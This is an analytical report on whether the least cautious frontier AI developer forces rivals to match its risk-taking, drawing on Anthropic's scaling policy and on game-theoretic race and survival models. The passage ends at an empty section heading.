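# When Rivals Differ in Caution: Does the Least Cautious AI Developer Set the Pace?

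## The argument and what would have to be true for it to hold

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Policy writers call them frontier developers. Each has to decide how long to test a new model before release, how heavily to guard it against misuse and theft, and whether to release it at all. Those precautions take time and money, and the companies do not all take the same ones. According to one argument, competition removes these differences because the company that accepts the most risk gains ground and the others must accept as much or stop being competitive, so the least careful company sets the pace for all of them.

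Anthropic makes this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Earlier versions committed the company to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The current version drops that commitment on the ground that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside commentary, also identifies the main justification for the change as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all frontier developers do and no single one controls it. Anthropic adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so the argument is a forecast, made by a company with a commercial interest in being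 free to keep up with its rivals.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Rivals differ in risk tolerance, meaning how much chance of serious harm a developer accepts for a given gain in speed, capability or market position.
2. Caution costs speed or capability.
3. Being ahead brings a disproportionate reward.
4. Developers that fall behind lose the means to compete, or to influence what others do.

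Therefore the least careful rival sets the pace.

In this report, "careful" and "reckless" mean that a developer tolerates less or more risk than its rivals. Neither word is a moral judgement, and the most reckless firm in a cautious field might be very cautious by the standards of another industry.

The cost of caution is the time, capability or revenue that a developer gives up by taking precautions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the term "safety tax" for a closely related idea, the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values rather than an equivalent unaligned one. Developers in the paper's model divide computing power between safety and performance. One parameter controls how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and it can be zero or even negative. In the paper's example, buyers of self-driving cars are unlikely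 to want one that is capable but unsafe, so safety work in that market is partly performance work. The cost of caution can therefore depend on the precaution. For example, a month of extra testing delays revenue, but a test may save revenue if it catches an embarrassing fault.

The leader's reward depends on decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in capability raises a developer's chance of winning the prize, or the share of it won. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a firm that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times in three. In a winner-take-all race, it would win every time. A developer therefore gains less by cutting a precaution to get ahead when a lead is less decisive.

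The last premise, about what happens to the runner-up, is strong if a company whose models are a few months old has to sell access at a loss while its competitors earn comfortable margins. It is weak if a fast follower, a developer that reaches the leaders' capability some months later and often at lower cost, can earn good profits. Influence is a separate matter from survival, and harder to measure. Anthropic could be right about the market but wrong that a developer must stay near the frontier to do useful safety research.

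### Where the argument comes from

An early formal version of the argument appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, later published in *AI & Society* in 2016. The report models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a "ratchet effect" in which every team cuts its precautions little by little until they reach a possibly very dangerous point where no team can gain by changing its own level of precaution alone (a Nash equilibrium).

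A year later, the blogger Scott Alexander popularized the idea in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He described "multipolar traps", competitions with no one in charge in which any participant can do better on the measure that counts by sacrificing something else of value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and those who refuse die out. In the end, relative positions are roughly unchanged and everyone is worse off. Alexander also named forces that restrain such traps: spare resources, physical limits and coordination. All three bear on AI. For instance, a developer with plenty of money can afford a precaution that would ruin a poorer one, and an agreement or a law can rule out the sacrifice. Alexander thought technological change would weaken all of these forces, which is a much larger claim than that the traps exist.

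### Why one developer accepts more risk than another

A developer considering whether to skip a month of tests roughly compares the expected gain with the expected loss. The expected gain is how much skipping the tests would raise its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning. The expected loss is how much it thinks skipping them would raise the chance of disaster, multiplied by what it would lose in a disaster.

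Rivals can make different choices about the same tests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose skipping the tests adds 5 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning and 1 point to the chance of disaster, and the developer values winning at 1 and counts disaster as a loss of 10. Skipping has an expected gain of 0.05 and an expected loss of 0.10, so the developer runs the tests. A second developer is identical except that it values winning at 3, so its expected gain is 0.15 and it skips them. A third differs from the first only in putting the added chance of disaster at 0.2 points, which lowers its expected loss to 0.02, so it skips them too. A fourth differs from the first only in that it would lose 3 in a disaster. Its expected loss is 0.03, so it also skips them.

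Apart from any profit, leaders may value the prize more because they fear what a rival would do with powerful AI. Armstrong and colleagues call the strength of this fear "enmity".

A developer that thinks the danger is smaller than its rivals do disagrees with them about facts, and it may still be quite unwilling to take what it considers a risk. Jensen and colleagues represent this disagreement as a belief about how easily safety can be achieved. It creates a statistical problem known as the unilateralist's curse, in which the developer with the most optimistic estimate may decide what gets built, even when every developer's estimate is honest.

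A start-up can have less to lose than an established company from a scandal or a large damages award, because it has less reputation and existing revenue at stake and is less exposed to lawsuits. These differences matter much less when the harm is human extinction.

The reason a developer is less cautious than its rivals affects what could change its mind. Better evidence of danger should sway a developer that underestimates the danger, and legal liability should sway one with little at stake. Neither does much to sway a developer that wants the prize more than its rivals do.

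### How this differs from a race between identical firms

Most race models do not require a reckless developer. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity and let them differ only in capability, though a footnote mentions differing enmity as a possible refinement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise treats the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) as a contest between two symmetric players. In such models, everyone cuts corners because everyone expects the others to. Evidence that competition makes AI development more dangerous therefore does not by itself show that the least careful developer is responsible for the added danger.

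In the model of *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), players weigh victory against catastrophe differently but all end up with the same level of safety restrictions, and the most reckless player's preferences alone determine which levels can last. If that is right, making the most reckless firm more cautious could make the whole field more cautious, at least until the next most reckless firm set the limit. Changing one firm would not have this effect if all firms had the same risk tolerance, but they could reach an agreement more easily because they would all want the same one.

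Differences between rivals also limit the most hopeful result in this literature. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players for whom losing control of AI can be worse than winning is good. A player that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85, so victory has a negative expected value once loss of control is about six times as bad as winning is good. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the result, concludes that a moratorium can then be the self-interested choice. But for a rival that put the risk at 1 percent instead of 15, the threshold would be 99 times. Between those two thresholds, stopping can be in one player's interest while racing is still in the other's.

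A laboratory experiment also suggests that individual attitudes to risk may matter less than the argument supposes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants' measured risk preferences did not significantly predict unsafe choices, but a rival's unsafe move in the previous round did.

### Three ways to set the pace

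"Sets the pace" can mean at least three things, and Anthropic's paragraph on the subject includes elements of all three. Two imaginary companies illustrate the differences. Company A tests each model for three months before release, company B tests for one month, and each starts with half the market.

In **matching**, a careful developer lowers its own precautions because a less careful rival has done so. B's models reach customers two months sooner, A's customers start to leave, and A cuts its testing to one month. The market may return to an even split, but A is now less careful than it was.

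Companies can also match a more cautious rival. Anthropic says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the announcement of its rewritten rules, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and similar documents do not guarantee similar precautions.

In **selection**, A keeps its three months of testing and loses customers, investors and researchers to B until it has a tenth of the market. The average customer now uses a model tested for 1.2 months, down from 2, though neither company has changed its precautions. If selection is at work, careful firms should shrink, or lose funding or influence, leaving a less careful field. Selection could also favour A, if B's haste led to an accident that ruined B.

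**Weakest-link risk** is a shared danger whose size depends only on the least careful participant. Suppose both companies' models could help someone make a biological weapon, and only A's model has effective safeguards. Even if A keeps its precautions and all its customers, the danger rises because the would-be attacker uses B's model.

Few real dangers fit that definition exactly, and it matters how far they depart from it. Jensen and colleagues consider two alternatives: every developer carries its own independent chance of causing a disaster, or only the winner of the race can cause one. Suppose A's precautions leave a 1 percent chance of disaster and B's leave 10 percent, with even odds of winning. The total then depends heavily on how the risks combine:

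| How the risks combine | A stays careful | A relaxes to B's level |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risk from each developer | 10.9% | 19% |
| Risk from the winner only | 5.5% | 10% |
| Weakest link | 10% | 10% |

The last row is the only one in which A's care does not benefit the public. Anyone who defends relaxing a precaution by saying that a rival has already relaxed it is assuming a situation close to the one in that row.

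The argument also depends on timing, because if B reaches the dangerous capability six months after A, A's safeguards protect the public for those six months. The interval between a capability first appearing at the frontier and a follower reaching it is called the lag. The weakest-link problem is most acute with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run or modify. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and nobody can recall the copies.

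### What would count as evidence

Matching is supported if a careful developer shortens its tests, loosens a threshold or releases early soon after a less careful rival has moved, and would otherwise have held firm. Timing alone is not enough to show this, because testing may have become faster or new results may have shown the danger to be smaller, and either would lead several companies to relax at once. A developer that keeps holding back a model while a rival sells a comparable one is evidence against matching. The clearest case is a unilateral pause, in which a developer stops without waiting for anyone else. A conditional pause, in which it stops or stays stopped only if rivals do the same, is weaker evidence against matching, because the developer is acknowledging that competition influences its decision.

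Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models as needed if it has a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors can show strong safety measures of their own. It makes no such promise if a close competitor lacks those measures, though it says it would strongly consider pausing even then. This policy would allow Anthropic to match a less cautious competitor, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic has done so.

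What companies ask of governments and of each other is also evidence of why they cut precautions. A developer that does so only because its rivals do should welcome a limit that binds them all, unlike one that thinks the danger is small. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* the heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, agreed. That is consistent with companies being caught in a race they would prefer to slow. But it is easy to agree in public, and support for a specific rule with penalties would be much stronger evidence.

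Testing for selection requires figures on market share, investment and staff. Careful developers should lose ground to less careful ones with similar money, computing power and talent. Selection is weak or absent if the careful developers hold their position or grow. The test also requires a ranking of developers by caution that does not depend on how they fared, because otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that the winner was the reckless one.

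Evidence about weakest-link risk would come from the harm that occurs, rather than from companies' conduct or accounts. The case for it is stronger if people refused by one model go on to do the same damage with a less guarded one, and weaker if safeguards at the careful companies measurably reduce total harm. Such substitution should be observable for ordinary fraud or hacking. For catastrophes that have never happened, there are no cases to count yet, and a year without one is consistent with either a low risk or a high risk and good luck.

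## Models in which careful developers match the least careful one

Economists have studied matching mostly through formal models. The model closest to the argument about reckless rivals is in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), by Mattias Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University. Its players differ in how much risk they will accept, and Polborn works out how careful each one ends up.

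### Polborn's model

In the model, two or more players each develop their own version of the same technology. Each player i chooses a looseness x_i, meaning how loosely to restrict its version. A looser technology is stronger, but it destroys everyone if its looseness passes an unknown threshold. F(x) is the probability that looseness x is past that threshold. The danger depends only on the loosest player's choice, so this is a weakest-link risk.

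If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability x_i^α / Σx_j^α, summing over all players. The exponent α measures decisiveness. If α is 1, the contest is the same as in Jensen and colleagues' model. If α is 2, a player twice as loose as its only rival wins four times in five. As α grows, the loosest player becomes almost certain to win.

A catastrophe costs every player 1. Winning is worth π_i to player i, and surviving without winning is worth 0. Player i's expected payoff is therefore

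(1 − F(x_max)) · (x_i^α / Σx_j^α) · π_i − F(x_max)

where x_max is the looseness of the loosest player.

The term π_i is player i's risk tolerance. A player with π = 0.5 is indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of winning and a one-third chance of catastrophe. A player with π = 2 is indifferent when the chance of winning is one-third and the chance of catastrophe is two-thirds. Polborn's example of π = 0 is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of a bomb igniting the oceans. Compton later accepted a risk below three in a million. A high π can mean that a player badly wants to win or has little to lose. It cannot represent a player who thinks the danger is smaller than the others think it is, because all the players use the same F.

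### Why all the players end up equally loose

Suppose one player is stricter than the loosest. If it loosens to the same level, its chance of winning rises and the chance of catastrophe stays the same, because only the loosest player's choice affects it. The stricter player therefore always gains by loosening to that level, as long as it values the prize at all. So in any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomizes, every player chooses the same x.

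Whether a common level can last depends on whether any player wants to go beyond it. Doing so raises the risk equally for everyone, but the reward is largest for the player with the highest π. If that player does not want to go further, nobody does, so the other players' values of π do not affect whether the level can last.

The condition comes from comparing the gain and the loss from a small step. At a common level x, each of N players wins with probability 1/N. A player that loosens by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, provided everyone survives. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by x·F′(x) percentage points, where F′ is the slope of F. A catastrophe would cost it 1, plus the π/N it could otherwise expect to win. The step does not pay if

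((N − 1)/N²) · α · π/(1 + π/N) ≤ x·F′(x)/(1 − F(x))

with π standing for the highest value among the players. The left side is the temptation to go further. The right side is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1 percent. The condition is necessary but not quite sufficient, since a player might also gain from a large jump. In the example below, no such jump pays.

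### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers and arithmetic that are not Polborn's. There are two players and α is 2. The technology is completely safe up to x = 1, after which the risk rises in a straight line to 50 percent at x = 6, the loosest level possible. So F(x) = (x − 1)/10, and the condition simplifies to π/(2 + π) ≤ x/(11 − x).

If both players have π = 0.5, the left side is 0.2 and the safest equilibrium is x ≈ 1.83, with a risk of about 8 percent. If a player with π = 2 replaces one of them, the left side becomes 0.5 and the safest equilibrium moves to x ≈ 3.67, with a risk of 27 percent.

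The careful player gets about −0.08 by matching its rival at 3.67. If it stayed at 1.83 while its rival stayed at 3.67, the risk would still be 27 percent, but its chance of winning after survival would drop from a half to a fifth, and its payoff would be about −0.19. Dropping out would give it −0.27, because it would still face the full risk but have no chance of the prize. So it matches, although it would get 0.15 if both players were at 1.83.

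A π of 2 is extreme. Polborn notes that almost everyone would refuse even the gamble at π = 1, a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe. But a decisive enough contest can produce a high risk even when no player values the prize that highly. In Polborn's numerical example, risk rises linearly from x = 0 and the prize is only a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe. His formula gives two players a 7 percent chance of catastrophe when α is 3 and 42 percent when α is 30. At α = 30, a player only 10 percent looser than its rival wins about 95 percent of the time, so it matters a great deal whether AI development is anything like that decisive.

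### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Polborn's model also has less safe equilibria. Maximal recklessness is always one, because once a rival has removed every restriction, a player that keeps some gives up its share of the prize without making anyone safer. In the worked example, two players with π = 0.5 could settle at any common level of recklessness from 1.83 to 6, and their payoffs fall from 0.15 to −0.38 as that level rises. Both prefer 1.83, but each will choose it only if it expects the other to.

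This affects how hard an agreement would be to keep. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so the agreement needs enforcement. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as the other does, so each mainly needs good reason to believe the other will.

Polborn's model contains both games. Two players with π = 0.5 face an assurance game if they can choose only 1.83 or 6. Each gets 0.15 when both hold at 1.83 and −0.27 if it alone loosens, so neither wants to loosen first. They face a prisoner's dilemma if they can choose only 1, the completely safe level, or 1.83. Each then gets 0.25 when both hold at 1 and 0.27 if it alone loosens. Mutual confidence could bring the pair down to an 8 percent risk, but they would need enforcement to reach zero.

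When one player has π = 0.5 and the other has π = 2, they can be playing different games. These are their payoffs if each chooses either 1.83 or 3.67:

| Outcome for the player concerned | Careful player (π = 0.5) | Reckless player (π = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold at 1.83 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| It loosens, the rival holds | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Both loosen to 3.67 | −0.08 | 0.47 |
| It holds, the rival loosens | −0.19 | 0.03 |

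The careful player prefers to hold if its rival holds, but the reckless player prefers to loosen whatever its rival does. When the reckless player loosens, the careful player matches it, which cancels the reckless player's advantage and leaves it with the added risk. It ends up with 0.47, compared with 0.83 if both had held. Both players would therefore gain from an agreement to stay at 1.83, and only the reckless player would have to be kept from breaking it.

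*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race to build superintelligence is an assurance game under assumptions that many AI leaders accept. Using reasoning similar to that in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, it concludes that if the other side pauses, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities at least that high. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold, because a side that has paused cannot win.

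The algebra is right, and it shows that a pause can make sense even for people who put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or less, contrary to a common claim. But a developer that puts that chance below its own threshold still faces a prisoner's dilemma, and rivals that know this have no reason to trust it to pause. According to the essay, verification and assurance are the hard part.

### How much depends on the assumptions

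Exact matching follows from the assumption that the loosest player alone determines the risk. If instead only the winner's technology can cause a catastrophe, a careful player makes the world safer whenever it wins, so it has some reason not to match its rival fully. In the worked example, against a rival fixed at 3.67, it would loosen to about 3.2, which is still most of the way to the rival's level.

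The danger also remains when every developer's precautions count. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) make the risk depend on a weighted sum of the winner's and the loser's precautions. Over the plausible range, the race became more dangerous as the loser's precautions were given more weight. Losers tend to be the weaker developers, who take fewer precautions, and each developer also has an incentive to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

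Polborn also assumes that looseness always strengthens a product. Where customers want safeguards, as in the self-driving example of Jensen and colleagues, a careful developer can ignore a looser rival as long as adding safeguards attracts more customers than it puts off. Loosening is also free in the basic model. When Polborn treats x as an investment that players must pay for, those who want the prize much less than the keenest player may choose a lower x and stay there. A careful company might therefore settle for a smaller model if the dangerous choice is how large a model to train, since training large models is very expensive. Full matching is then likely only among companies that want the prize about equally.

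Polborn's model also omits accidents that put only the player responsible out of business, because every failure in it hits all the players equally. Models of developer survival include such accidents.

### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

In Polborn's model, two rivals can create more risk than many. The term (N − 1)/N² on the left of the condition is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. With more players, getting slightly ahead has less effect on who wins, but a catastrophe is still nearly as bad for the player that causes it. In the worked example with π = 0.5, the risk falls from 8 percent with two players to 4 percent with five.

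Polborn proves this only for cases in which the highest π is at most 1. A very keen player has more to lose from a catastrophe when its share of the prize is large, and each new rival shrinks that share. With π = 2, the risk is slightly higher for three players (28 percent) than for two (27 percent). The proof also holds the highest π constant as players join. In practice, the newcomer might be the most reckless player. Adding one player with π = 2 to two with π = 0.5 would raise the risk from 8 percent to 28 percent.

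Polborn has since reached the opposite conclusion in a different model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out will suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). The careful player in the worked example prefers matching to dropping out for the same reason.

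These results depend on the number of firms, their resources and the size of the market, not on differences in risk tolerance. But under two of the policies that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider, developers could respond to another developer's caution. They find that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed could lead private firms to be more cautious too. If a firm had a way to commit itself convincingly to slower, safer development, its competitors should also slow down. Restricting computing power is less reliable, because firms in a market with few competitors may spend part of any extra resources on safety.

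*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, helps explain why models differ on how the number of labs affects risk. In Gan's model, labs with the same risk tolerance and capability choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research. The scenario starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three racing labs, this transition takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. With two, it takes nearly 28 months and the chance is 53 percent; with four, it takes under 15 months and the chance is 81 percent. Under a common rule chosen to maximize the labs' joint payoff, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

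Gan's model spreads the danger across the labs, so as more labs join, each lab's speed accounts for a smaller part of the danger and each has less reason to slow down. When Gan instead holds fixed the danger that each lab's work creates, individual labs may slow down as more join, although the total risk still rises in every case he calculates. In Polborn's model, the player that goes furthest adds the full extra danger however many others there are. The effect of an extra competitor therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from the single most extreme system or adds up across systems.

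Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, and sets the strength of the contest so that three labs race at that speed. His figures are therefore not evidence of how dangerous the real race is, but they do show how sensitive the risk in such a race is to the importance of being early. If being early matters half as much, the risk with three labs falls from 75 percent to 49 percent.

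### When recklessness comes from being behind

In several race models the players have the same attitude to risk and differ only in capability. Who cuts corners then depends on who is ahead and by how much.

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest always wins, and its precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. If enmity is at its maximum of 1 and the strongest team leads by 0.3, it takes precautions of 0.3 on a scale where 1 is total safety, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

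Knowing more about capability can therefore make disaster more likely. For example, two teams might have maximum enmity, and the possible spread in capability might be twice the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. The formulas in the report by Armstrong and colleagues then give no chance of disaster if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The chance rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if all capabilities are public.

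That result relies on the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery and colleagues instead allow luck to play a part, and their players differ in capability and share one level of enmity. When a small lead no longer guarantees victory, making capabilities public is often safer than keeping them private, because rivals that discover they are far apart compete less fiercely.

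*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states over time. One starts with more technical knowledge, but the other may catch up. In each period a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a safer and weaker version, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The model treats enmity as a feature of the relationship between the two states, so it too leaves out differences in their risk tolerance.

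In this model, a state that is far behind gives up unless the technology lets it win by cutting corners. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners, and may push the leader to take more risk too. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the shared risk rises as the laggard catches up, because the race becomes close. A developer that seems reckless by temperament might therefore behave carefully if it were ahead. Laboratory experiments can test this by placing people behind a rival.

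Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the total risk. Making a dangerous version of the technology somewhat safer may tempt a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have chosen a weaker version. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the total risk.

### What changes when rivals can respond

Polborn's players choose once and simultaneously, but real developers watch one another and react. Polborn notes that if players moved in turn, only the safest equilibrium would survive. In the worked example, this holds when both players have the same π. When their values of π differ, moving in turn changes the result more than he suggests.

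If the reckless player commits first and the careful player can respond, the careful player will match anything looser than 1.83. Going further would give the reckless player no advantage and only add to its own risk, so both stop at 1.83, and the risk is 8 percent instead of 27 percent.

If the careful player moves first and commits to 1.83, the reckless player's best response is about 2.83, well below 3.67. The risk is then 18 percent, and the careful player gets −0.06, slightly better than the −0.08 it gets by matching at 3.67. It would do better still by dropping out, because a rival with nobody left to beat has no reason to accept any risk. The rival would choose x = 1, and the careful player would get 0. The payoff of −0.27 for dropping out applies only if the rival does not change its choice.

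This reversal has limits, because a developer can rarely commit itself permanently, and a real company with no competitors would still earn more from a stronger product, whereas the prize in Polborn's model has a fixed value. But the reversal does show a gap in the case for matching, because matching is the best response to a rival whose choice is already fixed but may be a poor one when the rival is still deciding.

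In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time in response to each other. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can race at full speed or pace, which means keeping level with the threshold.

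Whether firms race or pace depends on how the risk compares with the rewards of progress. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed development raises its profits, b the rate at which its rival's lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. In the simplest case, the chance of disaster per year is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold. If that chance is less than (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is more than (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these cutoffs, either can happen. With illustrative values of 20 percent a year for a, 10 percent a year for b and one half for g, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent a year.

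In the middle range, the firms face an assurance problem. Both prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down while its rival races only gives up its lead. Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing, so they are not trapped into it. Since these firms count a disaster only as lost profit, they could accept a yearly risk of 4 percent that everyone else would find unacceptable. An agreement between them would not help, so protecting the public would require a rule imposed from outside.

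In Fudenberg and Koh's main results, the two firms can differ in capability but have the same profit function. An extension lets the profit functions differ, which is closer to a difference in risk tolerance. As long as the risk is not too high, pacing can then be permanent only if each firm individually does at least as well from pacing as from racing. One firm that prefers to race is enough to prevent it, just as one player with a high π is enough in Polborn's model.

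Pacing in that case depends on each firm's threat to race from then on if the other speeds up. The threat is weaker when a firm can hide its best models, because it can build a lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of risk, pacing can last only if the delay before the rival notices stays within a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to companies' internal models could shorten the delay.

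Suspicion of a reckless rival can do damage even if no such rival exists. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two identical firms. Stopping is permanent, and risk comes only from further development. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can immediately see whether the other has stopped, and both know that they are rational, they stop by a definite point.

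In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival is a type that never stops, which is a more extreme trait than a high risk tolerance. Monitoring is also imperfect, so a firm learns late that its rival has stopped. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof before stopping itself.

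## Models of which developers survive: when risk-taking wins and when it fails

Polborn's model covers catastrophes that hit everyone and so remove careful and reckless developers alike. Many failures threaten only one company. A faulty product can drive away its maker's customers or lead to a lawsuit that closes the company, while its rivals carry on. Such failures limit selection for recklessness because they remove reckless firms. Whether reckless firms still come out ahead depends largely on what second place is worth and on how many gambles a firm has to survive.

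### When only the best result counts

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found only partial support for economists' long-standing conjecture that winner-take-all contests, such as patent races, leave only risk-takers. They model evolution and apply the model to animals competing for mates, but it also fits firms if newcomers copy the last winner. Each player inherits a lottery, a set of possible results with a probability for each. The model randomly sorts players into groups of m. The player with the highest result in each group has m offspring, which all inherit its lottery, and the others have none.

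In one example, a safe lottery always yields 1, and a risky one yields 2.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1. When players compete in pairs, the higher payoff wins regardless of the margin, so the safe player beats the risky one two times in three and risk-taking dies out. Another risky lottery yields 1.5 with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise. It also averages 1, but it beats the safe lottery two times in three, so risk-taking takes over.

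Long shots do better in larger groups because someone usually gets a very good result, which only another very good result can beat. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that a "tail-dominant" lottery takes over in large enough groups. One lottery tail-dominates another if it is more likely to exceed some result and at least as likely to exceed every higher one. Their formulas imply that the gamble on 2.5, which dies out in pairs, takes over in groups of five or more. In a group of five, a lone gambler wins a third of the time, well above an equal share of one in five. A lone safe player wins only if all four gamblers fail, which happens slightly less than a fifth of the time.

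These results assume that losers get nothing. A player that gambles and ends up with 0.25 has no offspring, but neither does a player that comes second with 1, so a failed gamble leaves a player no worse off than coming second. For AI developers, that would be roughly right if every company except the winner went out of business. If runners-up can stay in business, a company that gambles risks losing that position too, and the model leaves out this risk.

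Dekel and Scotchmer's results are weaker when the whole population competes in a single contest. Suppose two lotteries each have an even chance of yielding 2, but one otherwise yields 1 and the other 0. In a large population somebody nearly always gets 2, so the lower payoffs rarely affect who wins, and neither lottery gains a lasting advantage. A risky lottery reliably dominates a large population if its highest payoff exceeds the safer one's. AI development could meet that condition if speed alone decides the winner, since a developer that skips months of testing can launch earlier than a careful rival ever could.

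### When winnings compound

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys research, including their 1992 paper, on a different kind of contest. Investors repeatedly divide their savings among assets and carry their wealth from one period to the next. Each investor's share of total wealth grows or shrinks, and there is no single prize. An investor whose rule gives the highest expected growth rate of that share eventually owns everything. Among investors who save at the same rate, the best rule is to divide the money in proportion to the true probabilities of the events in which each asset pays. This is the market counterpart of the Kelly rule, a 1956 formula for choosing stakes in repeated bets.

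An illustrative coin-tossing example shows why betting more can be ruinous. A coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a bet on heads pays even money. The Kelly rule is to stake 20 percent of current wealth on each toss. Staking 50 percent raises the average return from 4 percent a toss to 10 percent, but one win and one loss then turn 100 into 75. After 100 tosses with the expected 60 heads, the bolder bettor has about 3 percent of the original money, while the Kelly bettor has about seven and a half times the original sum. The bolder bettor's high average comes from rare runs of luck. The probability that the bolder bettor is ahead of the Kelly bettor falls from 60 percent after one toss to about 6 percent after 100.

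Betting too little is also a disadvantage. Someone who stakes 5 percent ends those 100 tosses with 2.4 times the original sum, but their share of the total shrinks. Compounding therefore favours whatever level of risk makes a firm grow fastest, rather than the most careful firm. That level could be higher than the public would want, because the calculation leaves out harm to outsiders.

*Behavioral Equilibrium and Evolutionary Dynamics in Asset Markets* (2020) presents a proof that, under very general assumptions, an investor can use a strategy that keeps a positive share of market wealth whatever the other investors do. A runner-up in Dekel and Scotchmer's contests has no such guarantee.

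Later research qualified the 1992 result. When investors choose how much to save and markets are complete, meaning that investors can trade claims on every possible event, their survival depends on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. Among equally patient investors, those with wrong beliefs gradually lose their wealth to those with correct ones. By this reasoning, a market might eventually remove a developer that underestimates danger but keep one that judges the danger correctly and accepts it.

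Even accurate beliefs may not ensure survival when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley describe cases in which overoptimistic investors push asset prices so high that well-informed investors spend more of their money now and eventually disappear from the market. AI companies' market is incomplete because they cannot insure themselves against most of the outcomes that matter to them. Investors who overestimate a reckless developer's prospects could keep it in business for a long time.

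Owners can also do well from a company that eventually fails. Blume and Easley cite work by Dutta and Radner (1999) on firms that maximize the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm never lets its reserves grow beyond a certain level, so sooner or later a run of losses bankrupts it. The best policy for the owners therefore differs from the one that gives the firm the best chance of surviving.

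### Short races and long ones

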